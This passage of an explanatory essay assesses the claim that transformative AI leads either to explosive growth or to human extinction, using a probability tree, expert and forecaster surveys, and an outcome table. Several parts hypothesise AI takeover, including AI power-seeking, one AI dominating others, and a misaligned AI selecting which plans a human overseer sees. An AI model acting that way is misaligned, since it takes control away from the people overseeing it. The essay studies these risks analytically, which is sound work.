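The chance of neither doom nor explosive growth doesn't depend on p3 or p4, which only divide the takeover worlds between those two outcomes. As a forecast for our own civilisation, "accelerate or vanish" therefore holds only if p1 and p2 are both near 1. Even if each is 0.95, the chance of neither outcome is about 10 per cent. If the claim is applied only to worlds that reach TAI, p1 can be ignored, but p2 must still be near 1.

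The tree's simplifications can make p(doom) too high or too low. It counts every uncorrectable AI as doom, although an AI with good goals does no harm if nobody needs to correct it. If only half of these AIs caused a disaster, p(doom) in the first column would fall from 19 to 16 per cent. The tree also assumes that TAI under human control carries no risk of extinction, but Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add some. If that risk were 10 per cent, p(doom) in the first column would be 21 per cent.

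### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

In the tree, growth explodes only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise continue to limit it. For Growiec and Prettner, full automation has to include managerial, political and military decisions.

Besides competition between firms, they see technical reasons to expect a takeover. An AI trained to maximise rewards may seek power on its own. One AI might eventually dominate the others, because a program can run on all available hardware at once. They expect the takeover to be irreversible, since AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's.

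The case for fast growth under human control starts from the difference between delegating decisions and losing the ability to reverse them. Shareholders leave nearly every decision to managers but can still replace the managers. People could similarly let AI run factories and laboratories while keeping a veto, which takes time only when someone considers using it.

Even regular human approval might not slow growth very much. Suppose each round of investment raises output by 25 per cent and takes a year to build. If people take another month to approve each round, growth falls from 25 to 23 per cent a year. If they take a year, it falls to 12 per cent, and if they take four years, to under 5 per cent. Approval would slow software research more, because a round there might take a month, and another month for approval would halve the speed of progress.

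A longer approval period would also put a country under more pressure from its rivals. After twenty years, an economy without the one-month approval would be about 40 per cent larger than one with it, a gap that a cautious country might accept. An economy without the one-year approval would be nine times larger than one with it, and few governments would accept that for long unless their rivals faced the same rule.

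Growiec himself finds that automating research alone would be enough for a tenfold acceleration, which also weakens the link between explosive growth and a takeover. Machines that did all the research would have to decide which experiments to run, but people could still decide on wars, taxes and where to build factories.

The harder problem is whether humans would really be in control. An official who approves thousands of AI plans a day without understanding them controls very little, and a misaligned AI could choose which plans to show the official. Fast growth under human control therefore requires reliable ways to check the AI's work. If half of the worlds without a takeover had fast growth under human control, the probability of explosive growth with survival in the first column would rise from 6 to 19 per cent.

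### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

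Researchers in the survey gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2042, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is close to the definition of TAI. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. They gave the automation of every occupation a 50 per cent chance by 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Switching from the task question to the occupation question is enough to move p1 for 2050 from above one half to below it.

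Researchers also estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

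Differences in wording probably don't explain the rise from 5 to 10 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question gave similar results in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. The sample is a larger worry because nine out of ten people contacted did not answer. Employees of the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented because these companies now publish less.

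Researchers who give a high estimate of the risk may still be more concerned about other problems. In the same survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one.

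These questions do not cover acceleration. The latest direct evidence from the same series comes from AI Impacts' earlier *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median respondent gave an 80 per cent probability that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within 30 years of machines reaching the human level. The question concerned technology, and output could speed up much less. Still, the median respondent thought a sharp acceleration in progress likely, whereas Growiec regards extinction as the default outcome.

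### What economists and forecasters expect

Economists expect far less acceleration. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, even though they thought AI would advance substantially by 2030. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

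FRI also described a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to FRI's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. For that scenario, Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a growth forecast of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, while the working paper gives about 4 per cent. Respondents also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent and the richest tenth to own 80 per cent of all wealth.

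Growth of 4 per cent for 25 years multiplies output 2.7-fold, whereas growth of 25 per cent multiplies it 265-fold. The forecast is therefore far from a technological singularity, but it doesn't directly address the filter claim, because AI in the scenario surpasses people at many tasks, while transformative AI would surpass them at all tasks. Growth models also predict a modest acceleration if people still have to do some essential work.

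Growiec wrote in 2024 that most economists think TAI will never be invented. In the FRI survey, however, disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the spread in forecasts than disagreement about how capable future AI will be. Persuading an economist that p1 is high might therefore change their growth forecast very little.

Medians can also fail to reflect unlikely extremes. An economist could give a 5 per cent probability to growth of 25 per cent a year and still have a median forecast of 2.5 per cent.

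Forecasts of when TAI will arrive vary widely too. Growiec and Prettner list dates from 2027 to 2047, the latest of which comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. On Metaculus, a website where users earn points for accurate predictions, the median date was 2032 as of April 2026.

In March 2026, Metaculus users put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, of which AI accounted for about 3 percentage points. The scoring favours low answers, because someone who wrongly predicts survival never loses points.

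People also disagree about how soon AI research might accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right if such a system improved AI no faster than people do.

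### Why the estimates differ

Many published risk estimates refer to different events. The table lists several, including those from two groups in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, no deadline | 10% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's part | 3% |
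| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Some studies count much smaller losses as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts consulted in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths, about 0.01 per cent of humanity, or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, so these answers are not evidence for a high risk of extinction.

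However, the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and the experts' estimate was almost six times higher. Experts know more about AI, but people who find it dangerous may be more likely to specialise in its risks. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions whose answers are known within a few years, and nobody can have a record of predicting extinctions. Participants also saw seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which may have influenced their answers.

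Selection can have a very large effect on these estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers did in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend a talk about it. Selection can also lower the estimates, because people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

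Views also differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the laboratory staff. This difference could reflect better information, since laboratory staff see unreleased systems earlier, or a shared habit of thought, since they work among colleagues who expect rapid progress.

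Some published percentages are predicted shares of votes rather than probabilities of an event. FRI asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to predict how other members would describe AI in 2030, and the average expert thought that 23 per cent would choose the rapid scenario. A correction noted in *Introducing LEAP* made this distinction clear. An expert could give that answer either because they saw a 23 per cent chance that everyone would agree on rapid progress or because they were certain that opinions would split 23 to 77.

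Estimates also depend on what people assume about policy. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low risk estimates would be a poor argument against restrictions.

The same commenter's discussion included the view that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent risk of extinction call for much the same policy. That is reasonable for safety research, which looks worthwhile at either level, but not for the decision to release TAI. In the welfare calculation with θ = 2 and a year of life worth 6 years' consumption, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 8 per cent. The researchers' median estimate rose from 5 per cent in 2023, which was below that limit, to 10 per cent a year later, which was above it.

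Even this comparison needs two adjustments. A planner who gave every researcher's view equal weight would use the mean of 18 per cent, not the median. The survey estimate also includes futures in which TAI never arrives and there is no release to decide on. If p1 were 0.8, an overall risk of 18 per cent would mean a risk of about 23 per cent once TAI arrived.

### The outcomes in between

"Accelerate or vanish" combines the speed of growth with the fate of people. Separating them gives six possible outcomes.

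| | Growth stays near today's rate or stops | Growth becomes about ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Modest gains, or a lasting halt to AI development | Machines do the work, and people can overrule them |
| People live without control | An AI keeps the economy from growing | An AI runs a booming economy |
| People die out | Production dwindles or ends | Machines carry on without people |

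Only the first two outcomes in the left-hand column contradict the filter claim outright. In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sketched four paths for American income per head: a continuation of the past trend, a small boost from AI, a benign singularity and extinction. The last two are the outcomes of the filter claim, but the bank treated them as the extremes of a wider range and saw little evidence for either.

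Modest growth could still greatly change people's lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters associated rapid AI progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot yet eradicate. In Jones's model, longer life justified far more risk than faster growth did. If people could gain much of that longer life without a takeover, the case for accepting the risk of a takeover would be weaker.

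Stagnation could follow from a worldwide ban on advanced AI, or from a war that destroyed chip factories. A planner with θ above 1 might also choose to stop, because further growth would add little to utility. An AI could enforce a ban that developers might otherwise break, but people would then depend on its goals.

Survival without power is the hardest outcome to classify. The AI Impacts question groups permanent and severe disempowerment with extinction, and Growiec and Prettner also count it as doom. But people also lose control in Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, because explosive growth in their tree always follows a takeover. The two outcomes differ in how well the AI treats people. The welfare formula leaves out the loss of power because utility depends only on consumption. Someone who values self-government might prefer 5 per cent growth under human control to 30 per cent growth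 under a benevolent AI.

Growiec and Prettner reply that human control would not last. How long it lasts determines p2, because a takeover that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a century. If a limit on AI had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving 30 years and a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100. Most adults alive today might then spend the rest of their lives in an intermediate world, even though the limit would eventually fail. The yearly chance of failure would have to be about 0.1 per cent for the limit to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century.
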